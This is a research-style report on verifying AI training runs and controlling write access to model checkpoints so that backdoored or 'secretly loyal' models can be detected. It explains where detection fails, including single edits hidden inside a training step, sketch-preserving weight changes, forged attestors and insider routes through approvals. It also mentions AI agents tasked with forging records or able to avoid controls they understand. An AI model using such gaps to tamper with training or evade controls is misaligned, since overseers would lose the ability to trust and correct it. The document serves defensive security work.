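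No single auditor could practically replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. Training is fully verified only once someone has checked every step. An outsider confirming a public model's history needs this openness, but a developer checking its own staff can avoid most of the slowdown by buying identical machines.

*Hawkeye* (2026) describes a possible way around the problem. The method reproduces an NVIDIA GPU's matrix multiplications bit for bit on a CPU, provided the verifier knows which GPU did the original work. Training could then run at full speed, but a verifier would also have to reproduce the other operations in each training step.

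### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines sampled replay with a small record of every step, so it stores fewer checkpoints. The system has a trainer, a prover and a verifier. The trainer runs the training and may be malicious, with control of the training script, data, memory and storage, like an insider who runs training jobs. The prover is a program on the same machine that produces the record. A malicious trainer may also control most of the prover, but not a small trusted part called the attestor. The verifier knows the initial weights and optimizer state and checks the finished record without running any training.

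The system handles each step in this order:

1. The prover records a sketch (a short summary) of the current weights, a hash of the optimizer state and a hash of the batch.
2. The trainer carries out the step, and the prover records a sketch of the new weights and a hash of the new optimizer state.
3. The prover derives a random number from everything recorded so far, which determines whether to replay the step. In the main tests, the chance was 1%.
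4. If the step is selected, the prover restores the earlier state, runs the declared update again and compares the results.

The trainer has to commit to a result before learning whether the prover will replay it. The prover signs each record, links it to the previous one and then discards the signing key, so nobody can change an earlier record without being detected.

The prover makes a sketch by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed matrix *Q* that has far fewer columns, then hashing the product. Suppose a row of the weight matrix holds three weights and *Q* is the single column (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Changing only one weight changes the product, so a change that leaves the product the same has to alter at least two weights in exact proportion, for example by adding 2 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second. In general, if *Q* has *l* columns, such a change has to alter at least *l*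 + 1 weights in every row it touches.

The verifier then runs a continuity check, comparing the sketch recorded after each step with the one recorded before the next. The weights should not change between those two moments, so the sketches should match. If somebody edits the weights between steps, or makes the program load a different checkpoint, the sketches should differ and the verifier will reject the record.

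### What a 1% replay rate can catch

If *k* steps are dishonest and the prover replays each step with a probability of 1%, the chance of replaying at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.99^k$$

| Dishonest steps | Chance of replaying at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Replay therefore works well against attacks that need many dishonest steps, such as training on undeclared data throughout a run. But a direct edit or a substitution needs only one. If replay were the only protection, the attacker would escape 99 times out of 100, so the continuity check has to catch a single edit.

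The continuity check can catch an edit only if it happens between two recorded steps. If the edit is part of a step, the prover will record the altered weights as that step's result. The next step will start from the same altered weights, so the sketches will match, and the chance of detection will fall back to 1%. Raising the replay rate would help, but catching a single dishonest step half the time would mean replaying half of the training.

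Liu and Sharma prove that the probability of accepting a record with at least *k* invalid steps is no more than a certain number raised to the power *k*. That number is 0.99 if the attacker altered only the optimizer state. It can be much closer to 1 if they altered weights without changing the sketch, because a replay then compares just one randomly chosen weight. With *N* weights in the model and a hidden change to *G* of them, the bound for one step is

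$$1 - 0.01 \times \frac{G}{N}$$

For a model with 2 billion weights and a *Q* with 41 columns, a hidden change could involve as few as 42 weights, which makes the bound about 1 − 0.0000000002. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing against a single small edit designed to leave the sketch unchanged.

The evidence for that case is experimental. Liu and Sharma used an optimizer to search for changes to a 100-million-weight model that would alter its behaviour on chosen texts while preserving the sketch and its behaviour on ordinary texts. In every result they reported, the sketch still changed by a detectable amount. This is encouraging, but they tested only one small model and a few short texts, and they did not test a working backdoor edit like Microsoft's.

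The proof also assumes that the continuity check works, meaning that the attestor makes every step start from exactly the weights that the previous step produced. In the theoretical version, the attestor can come with a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. To save time, the actual system instead uses a deliberately scrambled program on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the attacker can't alter it or extract its code. They gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to forge a record, and it failed, but they acknowledge that this was not a full security audit. An insider could spend far longer, and a successful forger could defeat both the continuity check and the replays.

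As with provenance records, the stages also have to be linked, or the verifier would miss a substitution between them. The verifier needs to match the first sketch of each stage to the last sketch of the previous stage, back to the random weights at the start of pre-training.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At poisoning rates known to be effective, a 1% replay rate almost always detected added, removed or swapped training text. They spread these changes evenly over the run, which gave replay many chances to catch one. On the model with 2.02 billion weights, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. They measured these overheads on two GPUs over 100 million tokens, whereas Olmo 3's pre-training covered 5.5 trillion.

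### Choosing which steps to replay

A verifier might catch more by replaying the steps that look most suspicious. Xia and colleagues tried identifying these from figures the trainer reports for each step, such as the model's loss and the size of the change to its weights. The trainer has to seal the full record before the verifier chooses any steps. The verifier then takes most of its sample from the most unusual 15% of steps.

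In one trial, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model for 100 steps and planted three violations. The verifier chose ten steps to check and accepted the first seven before it reached a false report and rejected the run. Checking took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Separate checks aimed at the other two violations caught both.

Whether it helps to focus checks on unusual training steps depends on the attack. When the dishonest steps used four times the declared learning rate, 9 of 15 fell among the most unusual steps. When the trainer secretly skipped updates, only 1 of 15 did. On a smaller model, guided sampling cut the time needed to reach a 90% chance of selecting a bad step by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate tests, but increased it by 38% for skipped updates. Xia and colleagues also chose the sample sizes using the locations of the bad steps, which a real verifier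 would not know. Someone planting a backdoor would try to make the dishonest steps look ordinary, so random selection seems safer.

Tests of SciCheck give further reason to distrust reported figures. Nguyen and colleagues had a verifier train a reference model under the same settings, compare its gradient statistics with those of the submitted run, and replay ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps. The tests used small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights. SciCheck rejected every run in which the trainer flipped the signs of gradients or corrupted the training data. But when a trainer skipped part of the training and filled the gap with slightly altered statistics from real steps, the statistical detectors did little better than chance. Only replay caught these runs. If the trainer faked 10% of a run, all ten segments would miss the fake part about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and in the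 tests SciCheck accepted 31% to 47% of such runs.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that SciCheck would catch tampering with a single segment, for example to plant a backdoor, only 1.5% to 12% of the time. SciCheck also doesn't require the segments to join up, so a trainer could submit honest segments from one run and the finished model from another. The solution is to check that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the final segment ends at the submitted model, which Nguyen and colleagues leave to future work. Training Witnesses already has a check of this kind. Verifying a run with SciCheck also takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as repeating the training once, mainly because of the reference model.

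### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show how a checkpoint was produced without revealing the weights and data, which a verifier would need to see in a replay. The trainer publishes short cryptographic commitments to the data and the weights, along with a proof that the declared training on that data produces those weights. Anyone can check the proof quickly. The method needs no trusted chip or attestor, and a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing.

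According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is harder to prove than a single answer from a model because it runs for a long time, each step depends on earlier ones, and much of it involves randomness. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) write in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that existing protocols prove the whole training process.

A second paper from the ReplayAudit team, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), reviews the time and memory the proofs need. The proofs use whole-number arithmetic modulo a prime, which AI chips handle badly, and must account for every intermediate value. Proving one LoRA step on a 7-billion-weight model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on one GPU only because the program works through the layers one at a time. A system called VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to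 prove each fine-tuning step on models of 3 to 13 billion weights, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) takes 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia, Xu and Wang found no model size reported for it.

These figures are for LoRA, which trains only a small adapter. Full training is harder to prove. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a proving time of about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image classifier that is tiny by current standards. Even if VeriLoRA's thousandfold slowdown applied to full pre-training, proving Olmo 3's 44 days of training would take about 120 years on the same amount of hardware.

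Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by proving the finished model's test performance instead. The trainer commits to a checkpoint, an auditor chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model does on them. For a 13-billion-weight model, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds, however long the training lasted. But the proof doesn't connect the weights to any training data. A backdoored model that behaves normally on the auditor's texts would pass, as it would on an ordinary benchmark.

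Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, which Liu and Sharma describe as a formal sketch that depends on dedicated hardware. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* presents a design for checking other organisations' use of AI chips. The design would replay random samples in isolated facilities, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback "if and when they mature".

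Secrecy matters when the verifier is a rival company or a foreign government, but much less when a developer is checking its own staff, because the developer can let a separate internal team see the weights. Replay is then the more sensible choice, as long as the suspected insider doesn't control the machines that run it.

| Method | Largest test | Cost | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
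| Training Witnesses | 2.02 billion weights, short pre-training runs | Up to 1.19 times the training time and 1.11 times the memory | The attestor on the trainer's machine |
| ReplayAudit | 14 billion weights, LoRA fine-tuning | Training 13% to 50% slower at 7 billion weights, plus the replays | Matching hardware and access to the weights and data |
| Open-1B | 1.61 billion weights, full pre-training | Five to seven times the training time, plus the replays | Enough auditors to cover the steps |
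| SciCheck | 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining | An honest verifier and an unpredictable choice of segments |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion weights, LoRA fine-tuning | About 1,000 times the training time | Cryptographic assumptions |

### Frontier runs and reinforcement learning

None of these methods has been shown to work on a frontier training run. Open-1B comes closest in one respect, because it covers a complete pre-training run, but it used only 48 GPUs. Combining results from different machines in a fixed order took 1.13 times as long as the usual method on two machines and 3.54 times as long on six. Part of the increase came from using six machines, since the method works best when the number is a power of two. How it would behave across thousands of machines is unknown. Liu and Sharma tested only dense models, but many current models are mixtures of experts.

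Crashes are another problem. Random replay would be worthless if a trainer could abandon a run whenever the prover selected a dishonest step, and then retry. Liu and Sharma's proof therefore treats an aborted run as a failed one. But long runs also crash by accident, and the Olmo 3 and Open-1B teams both lost time to failures. A frontier developer would need a way to resume after a real crash without letting a dishonest trainer retry.

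Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because it trains on the model's own answers and their scores, which don't exist before training starts. Replaying the update would show that the new weights follow from the logged answers and scores, but not that the declared checkpoint produced those answers or that the approved program scored them. Liu and Sharma's experiments cover only pre-training, and the replay tests on larger models used ordinary fine-tuning.

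INTELLECT-2's fingerprint check can help confirm which weights produced an answer, though it might miss a subtle backdoor. A developer could combine the check with a replay of the updates, but the record would have to show which checkpoint produced each answer, because some answers come from slightly older weights. A verifier also can't always repeat the scoring. They can rerun a programming test in a sealed environment, but if the model searched the live web during a task, the pages may have changed, and the verifier would have to trust the log.

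## Who should be able to write to checkpoint storage?

Hashes and replays can reveal a change after it happens. Access controls aim to prevent the change by limiting who can write to checkpoint storage. Banerjee argues in *Secretly Loyal AIs* that security measures of this kind need little new research and that the main bottleneck is implementing them.

### What each control stops

The most basic rule is that only a training job's own account may write checkpoints, and only while the job is running. Nobody can then open a checkpoint, edit a matrix and save the result. A researcher who wants a different model has to change the job's data or code, which other people can review. But the rule doesn't help if an attacker controls the code, because the altered weights arrive from the right account. RAND (2024) defines five levels of security for model weights and recommends that at least two people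 approve every update to sensitive code from the third level (SL3) upwards. It also says nobody should be able to bypass this approval, for example by forcing a change through or opening the files directly.

The storage itself can also resist changes. Banerjee recommends versioned storage for models, with regular audits. Versioned storage keeps the old file whenever someone saves a new one under the same name, so the developer can recover the original. It doesn't prevent a substitution, because a program that loads a file by name normally gets the newest version, which would be the attacker's. Write-once storage is stricter and blocks any change to a saved file until a set date. Banerjee and Aarne suggest it for training data, and it suits finished checkpoints equally well. The lock has to apply to administrators too. An attacker could still save a new file next to the locked one, so the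 loading program should check that the file's hash exactly matches the one approved for the job.

Locked files take up space because nobody can delete them early. If a 44-day run saved a 2-terabyte checkpoint every hour and kept them all, they would fill about 2.1 petabytes. Keeping each one for only 48 hours would take about 96 terabytes, but an investigator who arrived a week later would find nothing to compare. A developer could compromise by keeping the last checkpoint of each stage for years and the rest for days.

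Training, signing and releasing a model should be jobs for different people. Otherwise, someone who trained a compromised model could also approve it. For deployment, Banerjee and Aarne want a log of who approved the model, how it was tested and how the developer intended it to behave. An investigator could later compare the model's behaviour with what the developer intended.

Multi-party authorisation requires two or more people to approve an action. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit task force, apply it to operations on the weights of the most sensitive models, and one of the two people must be a specially vetted custodian. They suggest enforcing the rule by splitting cryptographic keys. In the simplest version, the key is a number *k* between 0 and *n* − 1, and the two people hold random-looking shares *a* and *b* such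 that

$$k = (a + b) \bmod n$$

With *n* = 100 and *k* = 37, the shares could be 82 and 55, which add up to 137, or 37 modulo 100. The person holding 82 learns nothing about *k*, because any key is still possible depending on the other share. Real keys are far larger. In better designs, each person computes part of the signature, so the whole key never exists on one machine.

Logs can deter an insider and help an investigator, though they prevent nothing by themselves. RAND already recommends at SL2 that all sensitive actions be recorded in a system that accepts new entries but no edits, and at SL4 that hardware protect these records. The people who run the storage shouldn't also run its log, and somebody has to read the log. In another post, Banerjee says it wouldn't be surprising if developers were moving too fast to run the checks that would reveal crude tampering.

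All of these rules are harder to follow in an emergency. A job may crash at three in the morning when only one authorised person is awake. Under US government guidance, which the SL5 draft reproduces, organisations should consider this risk before requiring two approvals for actions that may be urgent. A common solution is emergency access that expires after, say, an hour and alerts other people when someone uses it. This access can also be narrow, because an engineer dealing with a crash needs to stop a job or go back to an earlier signed checkpoint, and almost never needs to write new weights by hand.

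### Permissions for a four-stage pipeline

The table applies these controls to a hypothetical developer that trains a model in three stages and then compresses it. "Write" means creating new files, because nobody can change existing ones.

| Checkpoint from | Who may read it | Who may write it | Who signs it | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training job and evaluators, then the fine-tuning job | Pre-training job | Signing service | An evaluator and a security officer |
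| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning job and evaluators, then the reinforcement-learning job | Fine-tuning job | Signing service | An evaluator and a security officer |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement-learning job and evaluators, then the compression job | Reinforcement-learning job | Signing service | An evaluator and a security officer |
| Compression | Compression job and evaluators, then the servers | Compression job | Signing service | An evaluator, a security officer and an outside auditor |

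The next stage's job can read a checkpoint only after the approvers release it, and it loads only the checkpoint whose hash they released. The security team runs the signing service, which accepts checkpoints only from jobs running approved code. Storage administrators can add capacity and move encrypted files, but they don't hold the keys. Researchers can freely edit copies of the weights in a separate research area, but no pipeline job can load anything from there.

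Anyone who can change these permissions can grant themselves any of them, so a change to the table needs approval from two people in different departments, neither of whom trains models.

### Three insiders test the controls

Suppose that a researcher, a storage administrator and an executive each try to get a compromised model through this pipeline.

| Insider | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Save an edited checkpoint over the original | Blocked, because researchers can't write and the file is locked |
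| Researcher | Point the next job at an edited copy | Blocked, because the job loads only the released hash |
| Researcher | Hide a change to the weights in the training code | Succeeds if the second reviewer misses it, but leaves a record of the code |
| Researcher | Persuade colleagues to adopt a compromised model | Succeeds if they import its weights |
| Storage administrator | Replace a file or remove its lock | Blocked, if the lock binds administrators |
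| Storage administrator | Restore an old checkpoint with a valid signature | Blocked, because its hash is not the one released for the job |
| Storage administrator | Take the storage offline | Succeeds, but everyone notices |
| Executive | Order an engineer to edit a checkpoint | Blocked, because no engineer has the permission |
| Executive | Order an exception that lets an engineer write and sign | Only recorded, if both approvers obey |
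| Executive | Replace the approvers with loyal staff | Succeeds, and later approvals look normal |

The controls work best against the storage administrator, who can still disrupt training but can't easily plant anything. They also block the researcher's direct attempts, including changing the load path.

Banerjee guesses that persuasion would be the easiest way to get a secretly loyal model into use. The attacker would give the model a new capability that made it better than the alternatives, so colleagues would choose it on its merits. Hacking the storage or deployment systems seemed to Banerjee harder and more likely to be discovered.

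Banerjee proposes building each new main model from several teams' methods in one shared process, instead of adopting any single team's model. In the hypothetical pipeline, engineers could rerun a researcher's recipe from a released checkpoint, using data and code that others had reviewed, and never accept the researcher's own weights. An attacker would then have to hide the loyalty in the data or code, where it was much easier for Lamerton and Roger's monitor to detect than in the finished model. Every promising experiment would need a second training run.

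The executive's last two attempts also show that the software can check whether two authorised people approved something, but not why. If both obey an order, the log will contain two valid approvals. The log may help a board or a court later if someone outside the executive's control can read it.

### How much the controls slow research

Banerjee and Aarne expect many of these measures to slow work enough to deter companies from adopting them. Under RAND's SL3 recommendations, for example, security staff review sensitive actions before they happen, which can cause significant delays, and only 20 people can copy the weights. Many existing workflows, including those that use popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, wouldn't satisfy SL3 because they give users full access to the weights. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding on the systems with direct access to the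 most sensitive weights, so engineers there can run only signed code that has passed testing.

Experts disagree about whether such restrictions are worth it. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought this reduction was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The most expensive measures at SL4 and SL5 were also the most controversial.

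However, much of this burden comes from preventing theft. A thief needs only one copy, so every copy in a research area has to be guarded. An altered copy there does no harm to the released model as long as it can't get back into the pipeline. A developer worried only about tampering could therefore let hundreds of researchers read and edit copies freely, and restrict only what the pipeline accepts. A developer worried about both has to protect against theft anyway, and controlling writes as well probably adds only modestly to the burden.

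Another objection is that people soon stop reading what they approve. Suppose each of two approvers carelessly accepts 80% of improper requests. If they decide independently, 64% of improper requests (0.8 × 0.8) get through. If the second approver simply follows the first, the second approval adds nothing and 80% get through.

The best remedy is to ask for approval rarely. The 44-day run described above would save 1,056 checkpoints, and nobody would read that many requests carefully. In the hypothetical pipeline, the training jobs write these files without human approval, and people decide only on the four releases, changes to code and permissions, and emergencies. Code changes would still be frequent, so careless approval is most likely there. A developer could also occasionally send approvers an improper request to test whether they refuse it, much as Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting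 known-bad samples to test data filters.

AI agents could make the controls cheaper to build and run. Banerjee describes them as engineering problems of medium difficulty, and coding agents can now do much of this kind of work. Agents could also read every log entry, which no security team has time to do. But Banerjee recommends hiding the company's security architecture from automated researchers, because an agent that understands the controls can avoid them more easily. The agents that build the controls will understand them, so a developer could keep those agents separate from the ones doing research and have people review their code, though this would use up some of the savings.

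Agents also create a problem for multi-party authorisation. If one person directs two agents and both agents approve a request, only one person has approved it. The rule needs to count people rather than agents, and the approvers must not report to each other.

### The problem of senior staff

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that ordinary institutional constraints hold against executives. Access controls may even concentrate power, a point they make about data filters, where dividing knowledge between teams leaves a few people who understand the whole system. The same could happen with checkpoints if a few custodians held all the keys and owed their jobs to one executive.

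Still, a control that an executive can override may be useful if overriding it takes several people. Suppose that an attack needs the cooperation of *m* employees, and that each would independently report it with probability *r*. The chance that nobody reports it is

$$(1-r)^m$$

If *r*, the chance that each accomplice exposes the attack, is 20% (an illustrative figure), the attack stays secret 80% of the time with one accomplice but only 33% of the time with five. Separating training, signing and release raises *m*, the number of accomplices needed. An executive can try to lower *r* by choosing loyal people, and people who owe their positions to the same executive don't decide independently. Replacing employees with obedient AI agents would lower *m*. Banerjee similarly thinks it would be risky for an attacker to have one AI plant a loyalty in the next while the developer had automated only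 part of its research, because too many people could expose the attempt.

Banerjee's proposals for approving a new main model include an audit trail that nobody can change, sign-off by independent teams and regular external audits. External audits matter most as a check on executives, who can dismiss an employee for refusing an order but have less power over someone at another organisation.

The auditor could hold the hash of every released checkpoint in a record that no executive could rewrite. Ideally, the auditor would also hold a full copy of each checkpoint, to show what had changed and to restore the original. But this conflicts with RAND's advice to keep weights in a small number of central locations, because thieves could target the auditor's copy instead. As a compromise, the auditor could store an encrypted copy while the developer keeps the key, so that a thief would need both.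 An executive could still destroy the key to prevent a comparison, so a third party such as an escrow agent should hold a spare.

An auditor's copy of a checkpoint can expose only changes made after the auditor received it. If an executive had the developer train a secretly loyal model from the start, the auditor would receive compromised checkpoints with valid hashes. Catching this would require auditing the data and code and replaying part of the training. The auditor also has to be willing to object to the client that pays it, and hiring an outside auditor doesn't guarantee this, as happened at Enron, one of Banerjee and Aarne's examples of unaccountable power.

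Better vetting may not solve the problem either. The SL5 draft proposes five tiers of staff checks and calls them the closest that private organizations can feasibly get to government security clearance. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether these checks would be good enough without government involvement. Vetting also offers little protection against an executive who sets the vetting policy.

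### Rules about stolen weights

Most existing standards for protecting weights concern theft. RAND's report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and excludes the protection of a model's integrity. Its security levels run from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. Protection against insiders starts at SL3.

Some of these measures also hinder tampering, such as two-person approval for code and the SL3 rule that everyone must renew their access periodically. Others protect only against copying. For example, one SL3 option lets researchers upload any code and data to a server that holds the weights, as long as the server sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. But the limit doesn't apply to uploads, and a rank-one edit to a large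 matrix can fit in about 40 kilobytes anyway, so the weights could still be easy to tamper with.

RAND comes closest to addressing alteration when it recommends a "gold image", a read-only, hashed master copy of the software that protects the weights, which the developer frequently compares with the software in use. RAND notes that one could extend this strategy to protect the integrity of the whole system, but that this was not its focus. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), is also about keeping secrets, in this case research ideas. It suggests that programmes against insider threats are achievable within recognisable corporate structures, but that the two highest levels would probably reshape how organisations operate.

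Company policies have also focused on theft. In 2024, RAND found that voluntary frameworks such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's still lacked concrete plans for security measures. The frameworks became more specific in 2025. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May of that year, it said the security measures were meant to make weights harder to steal. One of them required two people to approve access to weights, which also helps against tampering. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise tied its security levels to the risk of someone copying the weights out, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required security controls for models with dangerous capabilities. Companies revise these policies often.

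The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to protect them against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. "Unauthorised access" is broad enough to cover an outsider who writes to a checkpoint, but it less clearly covers an employee who misuses access the company granted.

### Rules about altered weights

The SL5 draft of March 2026 goes further than RAND because it lists integrity among its aims, alongside confidentiality and availability. Its dual-authorisation rule covers operations on weights in general, not just copying. It also requires AI chips to check code for a valid signature before running it, which would make it harder to run an unapproved editing program. But it is a voluntary first draft, and the task force hopes to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029. The draft classes a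 misaligned AI model as an insider threat but leaves measures specific to it for later versions.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have measures, where appropriate, against attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. A substituted checkpoint would seem to count as a manipulated component. But the requirement concerns particular uses of AI and doesn't specify who should be able to write to a general-purpose model developer's storage.

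In the United States, six companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies commit to internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. They also commit to having an internal team check that these controls work and fix any problems.

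Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent committee of each board meet by that date to review compliance.

These commitments focus more on how models behave than on how people alter them. A control that keeps AI agents out of systems they shouldn't reach could protect checkpoint storage from those agents, but it wouldn't restrict a researcher or an executive. Reuters describes the external auditor's task as monitoring model safety, which doesn't necessarily include holding hashes or checking who changed a checkpoint. The companies could still include rules on write access in the minimum standards due in January.
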